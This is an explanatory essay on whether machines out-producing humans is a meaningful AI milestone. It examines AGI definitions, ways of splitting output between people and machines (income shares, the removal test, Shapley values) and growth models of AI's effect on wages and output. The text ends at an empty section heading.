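# Whether machines out-producing humans is a meaningful milestone, and which economic measures would track advanced AI

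## The idea of machines out-producing humans, and the economic terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do work for which people use their minds, such as reading, planning, calculating and writing software. People who follow the field have long looked for a point at which such machines would count as historically important. One economic candidate is the point at which machines produce more than humans do. It appeals partly because most countries already measure output and pay, while nobody agrees on how to tell whether a machine understands anything. But people and machines almost always produce things together, so the claim that one produces more than the other needs a careful definition.

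### Wordings of the milestone

For decades the best-known test of machine intelligence was the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing it with an "employment test", which would require programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the passage, in which Nilsson suggests measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can perform. The sample jobs in his 2008 lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner as well as office jobs such as computer programmer and financial examiner.

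Nilsson soon amended the test to ask whether machines could automate a job, whether or not any employer had done so. He did this because many jobs, such as making buggy whips, disappear for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, adopted this version and suggested listing economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and having machines take the exams. The post acknowledges that this is a little unfair, because probably no single human could pass them all. The distinction between what machines could do and what they are actually doing recurs in nearly every later wording of the test.

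The most quoted of these comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People who know the technology well can disagree about whether a given system meets that definition. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already did. Cotra countered that the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit.

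Part of the difficulty is the word "most". A pseudonymous engineer, ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, pointed out that over half of working people in England once worked in agriculture. Machines took over most of that work, yet it would be odd to credit farm machinery with most of today's economic value. Once machines do a job cheaply, people spend their money and working hours on other things, and the job's share of the economy shrinks. ParrotRobot would therefore measure AI's share after the economy has adjusted, and count AI as AGI when it still earns more than half of GDP, the total output of the economy. A commenter on the same page objected that this hides large changes. Someone in 1800 who learned how small a share of the 2025 economy mechanised farming makes up would conclude that it mattered as little as top hats. The commenter would rather measure the work by its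 value before the machines arrive. ParrotRobot replied that ordinary software would then also count as AGI if it slowly took over half of today's tasks over fifty years.

The definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI reached AGI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause's later forms in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this condition was in addition to a phrase about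 outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. A sum of $100 billion is very large for one company but is about a thousandth of annual world output.

Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the profit test with verification by an expert panel, and then with no test at all. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced an agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until the panel did so. The companies amended the deal again in April 2026. The payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" in Microsoft's words, and Willison concluded from this that the AGI clause was dead. A day earlier, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), had restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, this time without an economic definition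 of AGI.

Forecasters have preferred numerical definitions. Cotra earlier defined "transformative AI" as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming people use it wherever it is profitable. The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years; at 30%, output would double in under three. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, which quotes Cotra's definition, objects to using growth as a measure because growth lags the capabilities that cause it by an unknown amount of time. It still prefers Cotra's definition to waiting for the first year in which world output doubles, presumably because assuming that people use the software wherever it is profitable removes part of the lag.

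In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used tasks instead of growth rates. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person does with the brain or could in principle do remotely, so even a plumber's work includes some. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that the AI can perform the task and that there is enough computing power to run a copy for every person who now does it.

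Davidson admits that the starting point of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A one-off success such as automated driving might reach 5% by itself, and at 50% the transformation could already be under way. But the 20% can be converted into dollars. World GDP is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so AI that did 20% of that work would add something like $10 trillion a year. Fixing the weights at 2020 also settles the dispute about farm machinery, because it measures the value of tasks before the economy adjusts. Davidson acknowledges the drawback that the economy has no fixed list of tasks and AI will help to add new ones.

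### Three meanings of "out-produce"

Underneath these wordings the verb itself has at least three meanings, and a grain farm shows how far apart they can be.

One sense of out-producing humans is producing a greater volume. A combine harvester cuts and threshes nearly all the grain on a modern farm, so by the tonne it out-produces everyone who works there. But someone drove it, so the comparison depends on how much of the grain we credit to the machine and how much to the driver. Adding tonnes of wheat to pages of translation also requires putting prices on both.

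Another measure is income. When the farm sells its grain, part of the proceeds goes to the people who worked on it and part to whoever owns the land and machinery. The harvester earns nothing, so a machine's income means the income its owner gets from it. By this measure, machines out-produce people when owners' income from machines exceeds what people earn by working. ParrotRobot's threshold of half of GDP is a version of this, with AI in place of machines in general.

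The last sense is removal, which measures how much output would fall if either the humans or the machines were taken away. Cotra, in a separate piece in Planned Obsolescence, applies this test to agriculture. Without its machines, a modern farm would probably lose well over 90% of its yield. Without people it would lose all of it, because tractors do not plant and harvest by themselves. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because each side needs the other. Cotra builds three thresholds on the test. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce something, however little, with no humans at all. It reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the humans would, which is what "out-produce" means in the removal sense. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the humans left, as already happens in chess, where a human partner only slows the computer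 down.

Cotra has also proposed a much more demanding milestone of the same type, a population of AI systems that could maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died. Reaching it depends on deployment as well as ability, because AI systems capable of running power stations would still fail if people had never given them control of the stations.

### One firm's accounts

Statistical offices come closest to measuring the income meaning, and the accounts of a small business can illustrate most of the vocabulary. An imaginary bakery, for example, owns its building and ovens, employs six people who together work 12,000 hours a year, and, for simplicity, pays no taxes.

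| Item | Amount in the year |
|---|---|
| Sales of bread | $1,000,000 |
| Flour, power, packaging and other purchases | $400,000 |
| Value added | $600,000 |
| of which wages and benefits | $360,000 |
| of which income of the owners | $240,000 |

Value added is the value of a producer's output minus the cost of the goods and services it buys to make that output. If a bakery sells $1 million worth of bread and buys $400,000 worth of flour and electricity to make it, its value added is $600,000. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the sum of value added over all producers in an economy. Adding up sales instead would count the flour twice, once when the mill sells it and again as part of the price of the bread. If the bakery also pays a monthly fee for an AI system that plans its orders, the fee counts as a purchase, and the corresponding value added appears in the accounts of the AI company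 and its suppliers.

The labour share is the part of income paid for work, as wages and benefits, which here is $360,000 out of $600,000, or 60%. The capital share is the remaining 40%. The owners' $240,000 has to cover wear on the ovens and a return on the building and the land under it, and it includes whatever extra the bakery can charge because it is the only one in town. The accounts don't show how much of the $240,000 came from the ovens, and a national capital share combines these components in the same way.

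Labour productivity is value added per hour of work. A bakery that adds $600,000 of value in 12,000 hours of work has a labour productivity of $50 an hour. A better oven raises that figure even if the bakers work just as they did before, so labour productivity does not measure how good the workers are.

Tracking these measures over time requires removing the effect of price changes. If the prices of bread and flour both rise by 5% and nothing else changes, value added rises by 5% even though bakers make no more bread. Statisticians therefore divide money values by a price index, called the deflator, to get quantities.

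Suppose next year's value added is 7% higher after that correction. Hours have not changed, so labour productivity is also up 7%. The owners have bought equipment that enlarged their capital by 10%. How much of the growth did the new equipment account for? The standard method multiplies the growth of each input by its share of income:

growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − labour share × growth of labour − capital share × growth of capital

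Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not account for. For the bakery, that is 7% − 0.6 × 0% − 0.4 × 10%, or 3%. It would include the effects of a better recipe, a better-organised night shift, or a mistake in measuring the ovens.

### What an income share measures

The formula treats 10% more capital as worth 4% more output because capital's owners receive 40% of the income. The justification relies on the marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input with everything else held fixed.

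The bakery pays $30 for an hour of work, including benefits. If another hour would add $35 of value, the owners profit by hiring for it. But the number of ovens is fixed, so each extra hour adds less than the one before, and the owners stop hiring when one more hour adds just $30. In a competitive market, where no firm is big enough to influence wages or prices, the wage therefore equals the marginal product of labour, which is the value one more hour adds. At the bakery, 1% more work is 120 hours, which at $30 an hour adds $3,600, or 0.6% of value added. The labour share of 60% therefore implies that 1% more labour would raise output by 0.6%. The same reasoning applies to capital, provided that doubling both inputs would double output. Where firms have power over wages or prices, workers are paid less than the last hour adds, so the labour share understates the effect of even a small increase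 in labour.

All of this concerns the last hour, and the first hours of the year are worth far more. With nobody in the bakery there is no bread, and a single baker makes the difference between none and some. Yet the bakery pays every hour the same $30, the value of the one it could most easily do without. A common textbook formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, shows what this does to the removal test. Write Y for output, K for capital, L for labour and A for the level of TFP, and let the bakery's output be

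Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Under competition, labour in this economy earns 60% of income, whatever the quantities of labour and capital. Removing 1% of the labour reduces output by 0.6%, as that share implies. Removing half the labour reduces output by 34%, removing nine tenths reduces it by 75%, and removing all the labour reduces it to zero. Removing all the capital also reduces output to zero, although capital earns only 40% of income.

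How quickly the losses grow depends on how easily the inputs can replace each other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines. The Cobb–Douglas formula has an elasticity of exactly one. Below one, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can produce, as when each oven needs its own baker. Above one, the inputs can replace each other fairly easily.

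The elasticity also determines how income shares change when one input grows faster than the other. Suppose the number of machines grows 10% relative to labour. If the elasticity is 0.5, the return on a machine falls by about 20% relative to the wage, so machine owners' income falls by about 10% relative to labour's, even though there are more machines. If the elasticity is 2, the relative return falls by only about 5%, and the owners' relative income rises by about 5%. The faster-growing input's share of income therefore rises when the elasticity is above one and falls when it is below one.

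An elasticity above one also lets machines produce something on their own, which is what Cotra calls adequacy. Even then, income shares do not generally equal the losses in the removal test. In the standard formula with an elasticity of 2, and labour again earning 60%, removing all the people would cut output by 84%, and removing all the machines would cut it by 64%. The loss matches the income share only if machines can replace workers at a constant rate, from the first worker to the last.

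## Ways of dividing joint output between people and machines

Two bakers working separately can tell who produces more by counting loaves. If one mixes the dough and the other bakes it, every loaf is the work of both. People and machines nearly always produce things jointly like this, so crediting each with part of the output requires a rule for splitting it.

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill argued that output can't be meaningfully divided between two contributors when both are indispensable. Some earlier economists had held that nature contributes more to production in farming than in manufacturing. Mill considered this as meaningless as asking "which half of a pair of scissors has most to do" with the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to their product, thirty.

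That point seems right for output as a whole, but narrower questions do have answers, such as how much work each side did, how much it earned, how many of the tasks it performed, or how much output would fall if it left. Another measure, the Shapley value from game theory, averages what a participant adds on joining across every order in which the participants could have joined. For the same workplace, these rules for crediting output can give people anything from 9% to 100% of the credit.

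### One office at three stages

Imagine an economy whose only product is translated pages. Software drafts the pages and people check them. Write M for the hours of drafting in a day and H for the hours of checking, and let the number of finished pages be

Y = M × H / (M + H)

Under this formula, a page takes 1 + M/H hours of drafting and 1 + H/M hours of checking. Extra drafting reduces checking time, since a page with several drafts to choose from needs fewer corrections, but checking always takes at least one hour a page. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so drafting and checking are complements.

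At stage A, the office uses 100 machine hours (M) and 100 human hours (H) to finish 50 pages. One more hour of human checking would add M²/(M + H)² pages, which here is a quarter of a page. If the labour market is competitive, the hourly wage equals the value of that quarter page, so people earn the value of 25 pages for their 100 hours, half of the total.

At stage B the owners run ten times as much software, so M is 1,000. Output rises only to 90.9 pages, because checking is now scarce. An extra hour of checking adds 0.83 of a page, while an extra hour of drafting adds less than a hundredth of a page. The wage bill therefore rises to 82.6 pages, or 90.9% of income, and the owners earn 8.3 pages from 1,000 machine-hours, compared with 25 pages from 100 machine-hours before.

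At stage C the software can now check as well as people do, while people still cannot draft. The office has 1,100 hours to divide between the two tasks and produces the most by spending 550 on each. People do 100 hours of the checking and software does the other 450. Output rises to 275 pages. An extra human hour again adds a quarter of a page, so the wage bill falls back to 25 pages, or 9.1% of income.

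| | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, in pages | 50 | 90.9 | 275 |
| Wage bill, in pages | 25 | 82.6 | 25 |
| People's share of hours worked | 50% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| People's share of income | 50% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Tasks that only people can do | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | none |
| Output lost if the people leave | 100% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Output lost if the machines go | 100% | 100% | 100% |
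| People's Shapley value, as a share of output | 50% | 50% | 4.5% |

The measures differ because people and software can each do something the other cannot. If people at stage C could both draft and check, their 100 hours alone would make 25 pages, the software alone would make 250, and together they would make 275. People's share of hours, their share of income, the loss from removing them and their Shapley value would then all be 9.1%.

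Counting hours in the office is like measuring volume, and it depends on an arbitrary unit. If the owners moved the software to chips twice as fast at stage B, the same drafting would take 500 hours. People's share of the hours would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%, even though people and software would each produce the same number of pages as before.

Counting tasks has a similar weakness, because the result depends on how someone lists them. If drafting is split into looking up terms, writing a first version and fixing the layout, the machines' share of the tasks at stage B rises from half to three quarters. ParrotRobot, the engineer who proposed that AI should count as AGI once it earns more than half of GDP, suggested that in a simple economic model this threshold is equivalent to AI doing more than half of the tasks. That is true if buyers always spend the same fraction of their income on each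 task, whatever the task costs. Buyers in the office example do not spend this way, and at stage B the machines do half the tasks but earn 9% of the income.

### Small changes and large losses

Income shares avoid both problems, since markets supply the prices and nobody has to invent a unit, but they measure scarcity. Farmers paid rent for land, while manufacturers paid nothing for the natural forces they used, and earlier economists took the rent as proof that nature gave farmers more help. Mill answered that land has a price only because its supply is limited. If air were scarce and somebody could own it, its owners could charge rent too. Drafting at stage B is much like air. The office would produce nothing without it, but it is so abundant that its owners can charge very little.

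For small changes, though, shares are the correct guide. According to Hulten's theorem, if one industry in a competitive economy becomes 1% less efficient, total output falls by 1% times the ratio of that industry's sales to GDP. The rule uses sales, which include the value of inputs bought from other industries, because the lost efficiency affects everything the industry sells. ParrotRobot uses a version of this as a rule of thumb, saying that an economy is "11% bottlenecked" on a sector that makes up 11% of GDP.

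The rule of thumb fails once the change is large. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that the retail chain Walmart and US electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. Losing most of the country's electricity would plainly be worse than losing most of Walmart, because shoppers can go to another store, but Hulten's theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal damage. In their model of the US economy, large negative shocks to oil and gas reduce output more than similar shocks to retail trade, even though retail trade is the bigger industry.

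The share itself can change during a shortage, as oil's did in the 1970s. According to Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, after an embargo, production cuts and a revolution in Iran had reduced supply. The price rose so much that people spent more on less oil. A further loss of a given size would therefore have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. Allowing for the change in share raises Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the world output lost to the oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61%. The share going to human work behaves the same way at stage B, where people receive a high share of income because their work is the scarce input.

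The removal test measures the large loss directly, but it requires a case where a whole input disappeared. This happened in Chile in February 2025, when the power failed nationwide. In *Zero Energy Day*, Gonzales, Ito and Reguant combined electricity data with transaction records and found that economic activity fell by 35% on the day of the blackout. According to the University of Chicago, about half of the loss was recovered over the next four days as people made purchases they had put off.

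A loss of 35% is far more than electricity's share of sales would suggest, but far less than a total loss. It also applies only to an interruption short enough for people to wait out. People cannot postpone a month of meals, so a longer blackout would presumably have caused greater losses per day, at least until they found substitutes. A removal test therefore needs a stated duration. The percentages in the table are for a permanent removal, after which the remaining side produces as much as it can without learning anything new.

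As on Cotra's farm, the two losses can add up to more than the total, and at stages A and B they come to 200%. They can also add up to little or nothing, as when two people make the same discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, so mathematics would have lost little if only one of them had been missing, and neither gets much credit under the removal test. The same would be true of two AI companies if each could serve all of the other's customers.

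### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing credit into shares that always add up to 100%. The rule treats participants as arriving one at a time and credits each with the increase in the total when they arrive. A late arrival may get a lot of credit only because the others were already there, so the rule averages each participant's credit over every possible order. Newton and Leibniz would each get half the credit for calculus, because either could have produced it alone and each arrives first in half the orders. Shapley's is the only rule that divides the whole total, treats interchangeable participants equally, gives nothing to a participant who never adds anything, and gives the same answer whether two projects are divided separately or together.

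In the office example, the people count as one participant and the machines as the other, so there are only two orders in which they can arrive. At stage C, people add nothing if they arrive first, because they cannot draft. If they arrive second, they raise output from 250 pages to 275. Their average contribution is 12.5 pages, or 4.5% of output, which is half of what they earn in wages. At stages A and B, all the output is added by whoever arrives second, so each participant gets half at both stages, even though software increases tenfold between them.

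The result changes if every hour of work counts as a separate participant. At stage B, an hour of checking that arrives at a random moment will typically find about ten hours of drafting for each hour of checking already there. It will add about 0.83 of a page, which is the hourly wage. Across all human hours, people then receive 90.9% of output instead of 50%. Hart, in *Measure-Based Values of Market Games*, describes the general principle that, under perfect competition, a competitive market could also produce the division of output given by Shapley values. This principle requires output to respond smoothly as participants join. Where it does not, the Shapley value for a very large number of participants may not exist.

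The Shapley value therefore depends on whether humanity counts as a single party or each worker counts separately. Counting workers separately gives nearly the same answer as the payroll. It is also probably the better description of markets, because workers do not join or leave the economy as one body. But the question of which side produces more is about people and machines as two groups.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

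Cotra's three thresholds use only the removal test, one sector at a time, so they avoid splitting the credit. Cotra starts, in Planned Obsolescence, from the premise that every major sector is like the farm, where taking the people out has always meant losing 100% of output. By this measure, human labour is as necessary now as it was before the past thousand years of mechanisation.

Adequacy is the point at which machines can keep a sector going by themselves, however badly, so the output lost by removing people first falls below 100%. Suppose the software in stage B becomes able to check, but takes 100 hours to do what a person does in one. With people present, the office gains nothing by using it for checking, so output, wages and income shares stay the same. If the people left, the software would put about 91 hours into drafting and 909 into checking, and would finish 8.3 pages. Removing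 the people would now reduce output by 91% instead of 100%, but this change would not appear in any set of accounts.

Cotra expects the same difficulty in AI research, since no company would hand its research over to AI systems that could barely do it. Cotra guessed that existing AI agents were not yet adequate at AI research and that without people their progress would stop within weeks, but was not confident, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might advance the field a little over years.

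Parity comes when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. It depends on how well people would manage alone as well as on what the machines can do. People in the office cannot draft, so removing the software always eliminates all output, and the office reaches parity and adequacy at the same time. On a farm the two thresholds are further apart, because people with hand tools could still grow something.

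The comparison also depends on which machines are removed. An airline could carry nobody without aircraft, but might lose only some efficiency without AI. For AI research, Cotra removes the AI systems but leaves the researchers their computers, which makes parity much harder to reach than if the computers were removed too. Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research by a standard somewhat beyond parity, under which a leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. Cotra calls the 25% fairly arbitrary.

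The office at stage C is well past parity, and the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows that its arithmetic does not depend on the particular formula. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of that work or its price rises without limit. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work and there is enough computing power to run them, human work and machine work stop multiplying each other and start to add. Leaving aside any non-essential work that stays with people, output becomes

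Y = A × (computing power + human work)

where human work is measured by the computing power that it would take to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. At stage C, A is a quarter of a page and an hour of human work replaces one machine-hour, which gives 0.25 × (1,000 + 100), or 275 pages.

Restrepo's paper ends with a removal test. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." The office example shows a similar pattern. Losing half of the people cuts output by 48% at stage B and by 4.5% at stage C. With 10,000 machine-hours at stage C, it would cut output by 0.5%. This result depends mostly on the premise that machines can do all essential work, including physical work and care. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch. If some essential task will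 always need a person, the economy would stay at something like stage B.

In Restrepo's equation, people always add something, even if very little. Cotra's last threshold, supremacy, requires their contribution to be negative, as in chess. A player who wants to win as many games as possible for a given amount of money should now use computers alone. A human-computer team can draw against another computer if the human defers to the machine on every move, but the human is then "pure deadweight".

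The two accounts differ because Restrepo's model leaves out the resources used up by working with people. Suppose that at stage C each hour of human checking requires an hour and a half of machine time for handing over pages and correcting mistakes. With the people, the office has the equivalent of 950 hours and makes 237.5 pages. Without them, it has 1,000 hours and makes 250. People can check as well as before, but they now use up more machine time than they save. Supremacy therefore depends on how efficiently people and machines can work together, as well as on how good the machines are.

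### Today's weights or later ones

OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "most economically valuable work". Deciding what counts as "most" requires weighting different kinds of work, and the weights change when machines arrive. Farm machinery took over most of England's work if work is weighted by the jobs of the time, but it does a very small part if work is weighted by today's jobs. The removal test does not have this problem.

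ParrotRobot prefers the later weights, and a commenter called robo prefers the weights from before the machines arrive. Robo's main worry is that AI might do any remote job at almost no cost while "human hands are still valuable". Nearly all spending would then go to manual work, so the later weights would give AI a small share of the work even though it had replaced every office worker. ParrotRobot accepts this description but denies that it is a problem, because people in that world would see that AI could not do most of the work around them and would not say that AGI had arrived.

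Robo's world is stage B, so we can use the office to quantify the dispute. At stage A, an hour of drafting and an hour of checking are worth the same. If we value hours that way, the machines do 90.9% of the work at stage B. At stage B's own prices, the drafting is worth 8.3 pages out of a total of 90.9, so the machines do 9.1% of the work.

The person from 1800 in robo's example really wants to know how much better off farm machinery made everyone, and neither set of weights gives that. Output in the office rises by 82% between stages A and B. Valuing each stage's hours at stage A's prices gives a rise of 450%, because it treats the thousandth hour of drafting as equal in value to the hundredth. Using stage B's prices gives 9%, because it treats even the first hour as nearly worthless.

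The same shift in weights affects national statistics. Industries in which productivity grows slowly tend to take a rising share of spending, as checking does in the office. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this shift reduced cumulative growth in US total factor productivity between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

Today's weights have the practical advantage of being known, as Davidson's 2020 values were, while the prices that will hold after AI has changed the economy are not. But a list of today's tasks becomes outdated, and ParrotRobot seems right that slowly automating half of it with ordinary software would not feel like the arrival of AGI. Today's weights are better for judging how much of people's present work is exposed, but the later weights better fit the claim that machines out-produce humans, because that claim is about the economy that results.

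The choice of method matters most while some essential task still requires people. At stage C, machines do all of the drafting and 82% of the checking, so they do at least 82% of the work however the two tasks are weighted.

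## What growth models predict for output, wages and the capital share

The translation office had a fixed number of machine-hours at each stage. In a real economy, people invest part of what they produce in new machines, so higher output this year means more machines next year. Growth models include this feedback, and economists use them to predict output and incomes if machines kept improving. The main models all predict higher output, but their predictions for wages and the owners' share of income differ, mostly because they are built on different assumptions about whether machines can do every essential task.

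### An elasticity above one

The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, studied one of the simplest of these models. By a singularity Nordhaus means growth that keeps accelerating. The economy has two inputs, labour and machines that process information, and all technical progress takes the form of better machines. A machine that becomes twice as good counts as two machines. People save a constant fraction of output and spend it on more machines. Output then grows according to a version of the bakery's formula:

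growth of output = capital share × (improvement in machines + growth in the number of machines) + labour share × growth of labour

Suppose machines get 10% better each year, their number grows by 5% a year, and the labour force stays the same. Output then grows by 6% a year if the capital share is 40%, and by 12% if it is 80%. The economy therefore gains more from progress in machines when the capital share is higher, and the elasticity of substitution determines whether that share rises or falls.

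With an elasticity below one, the share falls towards zero as machines become abundant, and growth in output per person eventually stops. Rapid progress in information technology would then, in Nordhaus's words, "eventually be irrelevant to the economy". With an elasticity of exactly one, the share stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. With an elasticity above one, the share rises towards 100% and labour stops limiting output. Growth is then approximately

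growth of output = h + s × (Y/K) − d

where h is the yearly improvement in machines, s is the fraction of output saved, Y/K is output per machine and d is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. Because machines keep getting better, output per machine keeps rising. The same savings rate therefore buys a faster expansion every year, and growth has no upper limit.

Nordhaus simulated this case with constant labour, machines that improve by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth takes off after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share passes 80%.

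Nordhaus was surprised that wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80, even though labour's share of income shrinks to almost nothing. This happens because the wage in this model is proportional to output per worker raised to the power of one divided by the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.25, each doubling of output per worker raises wages by 74% and reduces labour's share by 13%.

If labour starts with 60% of income, as in the bakery, the owners of machines begin to earn more than workers once output has grown 2.5-fold and wages have doubled. The capital share reaches 80% only when output is 243 times its starting level and wages are 81 times theirs. In this model, machines out-produce people by the income measure long before growth explodes, and there is no dramatic change when they overtake people.

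Consumers could also speed up growth by spending more of their money on goods that information technology makes cheap. Nordhaus shows that this effect can never raise overall growth above growth in the fastest-improving industry, so only substitution in production leads to a singularity.

Nordhaus argues that limited energy and materials need not rule out an economic singularity, because production can use less of them per unit of output, as computing has done. A desktop computer uses roughly one ten-trillionth as much energy per calculation as ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Savings like these could postpone physical limits for a long time, though presumably not forever.

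The model's predictions depend on whether the elasticity is above or below one, and Nordhaus could not tell which from the US data he examined.

### Weak links

Nordhaus uses a single elasticity for all work. Other models divide work into tasks and include weak links, which are tasks that limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. These models often take their name from the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer to build a model in which one poorly done task can ruin an entire product.

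In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks from people, and the remaining human tasks can hold growth down for a long time. Explosive growth is still possible if machines take over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) extended that model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, so plenty of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, which makes the elasticity of substitution between machines and people across the whole economy higher than 0.3.

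What would happen if machines suddenly became infinitely productive at some tasks and could do nothing new at the others? If those tasks make up a share s of GDP and σ is the elasticity between tasks, then

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an infinite supply of software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then apply the same calculation to all cognitive work, which they assume makes up a third of GDP. With their elasticity of 0.3, an infinite supply of cognitive work raises output by a little under a fifth. Output rises by half with an elasticity of 0.5, more than triples with 0.75, and becomes infinite with an elasticity of one.

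The calculation holds output from the other tasks fixed, so it leaves out any work the displaced office workers would do next. If they moved into the remaining tasks and raised output there by half, the total gain would be nearly 80%. The smaller figure is therefore closer to an estimate of the gain before people change jobs.

Charles Jones's latest article on the subject gives a similar figure, according to Conversable Economist, whose author edits the journal that published the article. Replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19% in that article, even though such labour makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives this result when the elasticity is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports for a newer version of the model.

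### Two simulations of the next decades

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, the economy spends part of its output on research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They simulate two scenarios. One assumes that machines keep improving at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in US private business. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

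With the first set of numbers, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate of 2%. With the second set, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Income can't actually become infinite, so some limit missing from the model would matter first. The second simulation also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the historical trend, so it differs from the real economy from the start. Jones and Tonetti treat the two cases as extremes and expect a mixture of them.

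The two simulations diverge because research feeds back into output more strongly in the fast one. In both, a 1% increase in output raises the research budget by 1%. In the slow simulation, the resulting ideas eventually raise output by about another 0.95%. Each round is slightly smaller than the one before, so growth stays finite. In the fast simulation, the ideas raise output by about another 2.06%, so each round is larger than the last and growth explodes. The explosion still takes about 40 years, because firms first have to automate the weak links.

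Jones and Tonetti also try three assumptions about the last human tasks:

- If 3% of tasks always require people, the capital share eventually falls to zero, and growth slows to the 0.5% a year at which people get better at those tasks.
- If machines eventually do everything, the capital share rises to 100% and growth explodes.
- If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the capital share stays at about 37% while growth keeps rising.

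In the slow simulation, the three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so during that time an observer could not tell from growth or the capital share which path the economy was on. On the third path, growth accelerates a great deal while the capital share hardly moves, which cannot happen in Nordhaus's model.

These numbers have changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti put income in 2060 at 19% above the trend in a January 2026 draft and 13% above it in the March version. By May, the fast simulation's growth rate for 2040 had reached 13%, according to Jones's slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The results are uncertain partly because the model's settings rely on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over each task in the past. In all the versions, though, the slow simulation accelerates only gradually.

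A post on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that the low elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer depend on human work, because adding machines can then relieve them. It also forecasts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, expect that people will probably keep doing some work for at least several decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient through the night or rewiring a renovated building.

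The post attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to this difference over robots. That seems right, because both sides expect AI to do most cognitive work. The author also objects that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI, but acknowledges that other weak links, such as energy, would remain even if the post is right about robots.

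### Estimates for the next ten years

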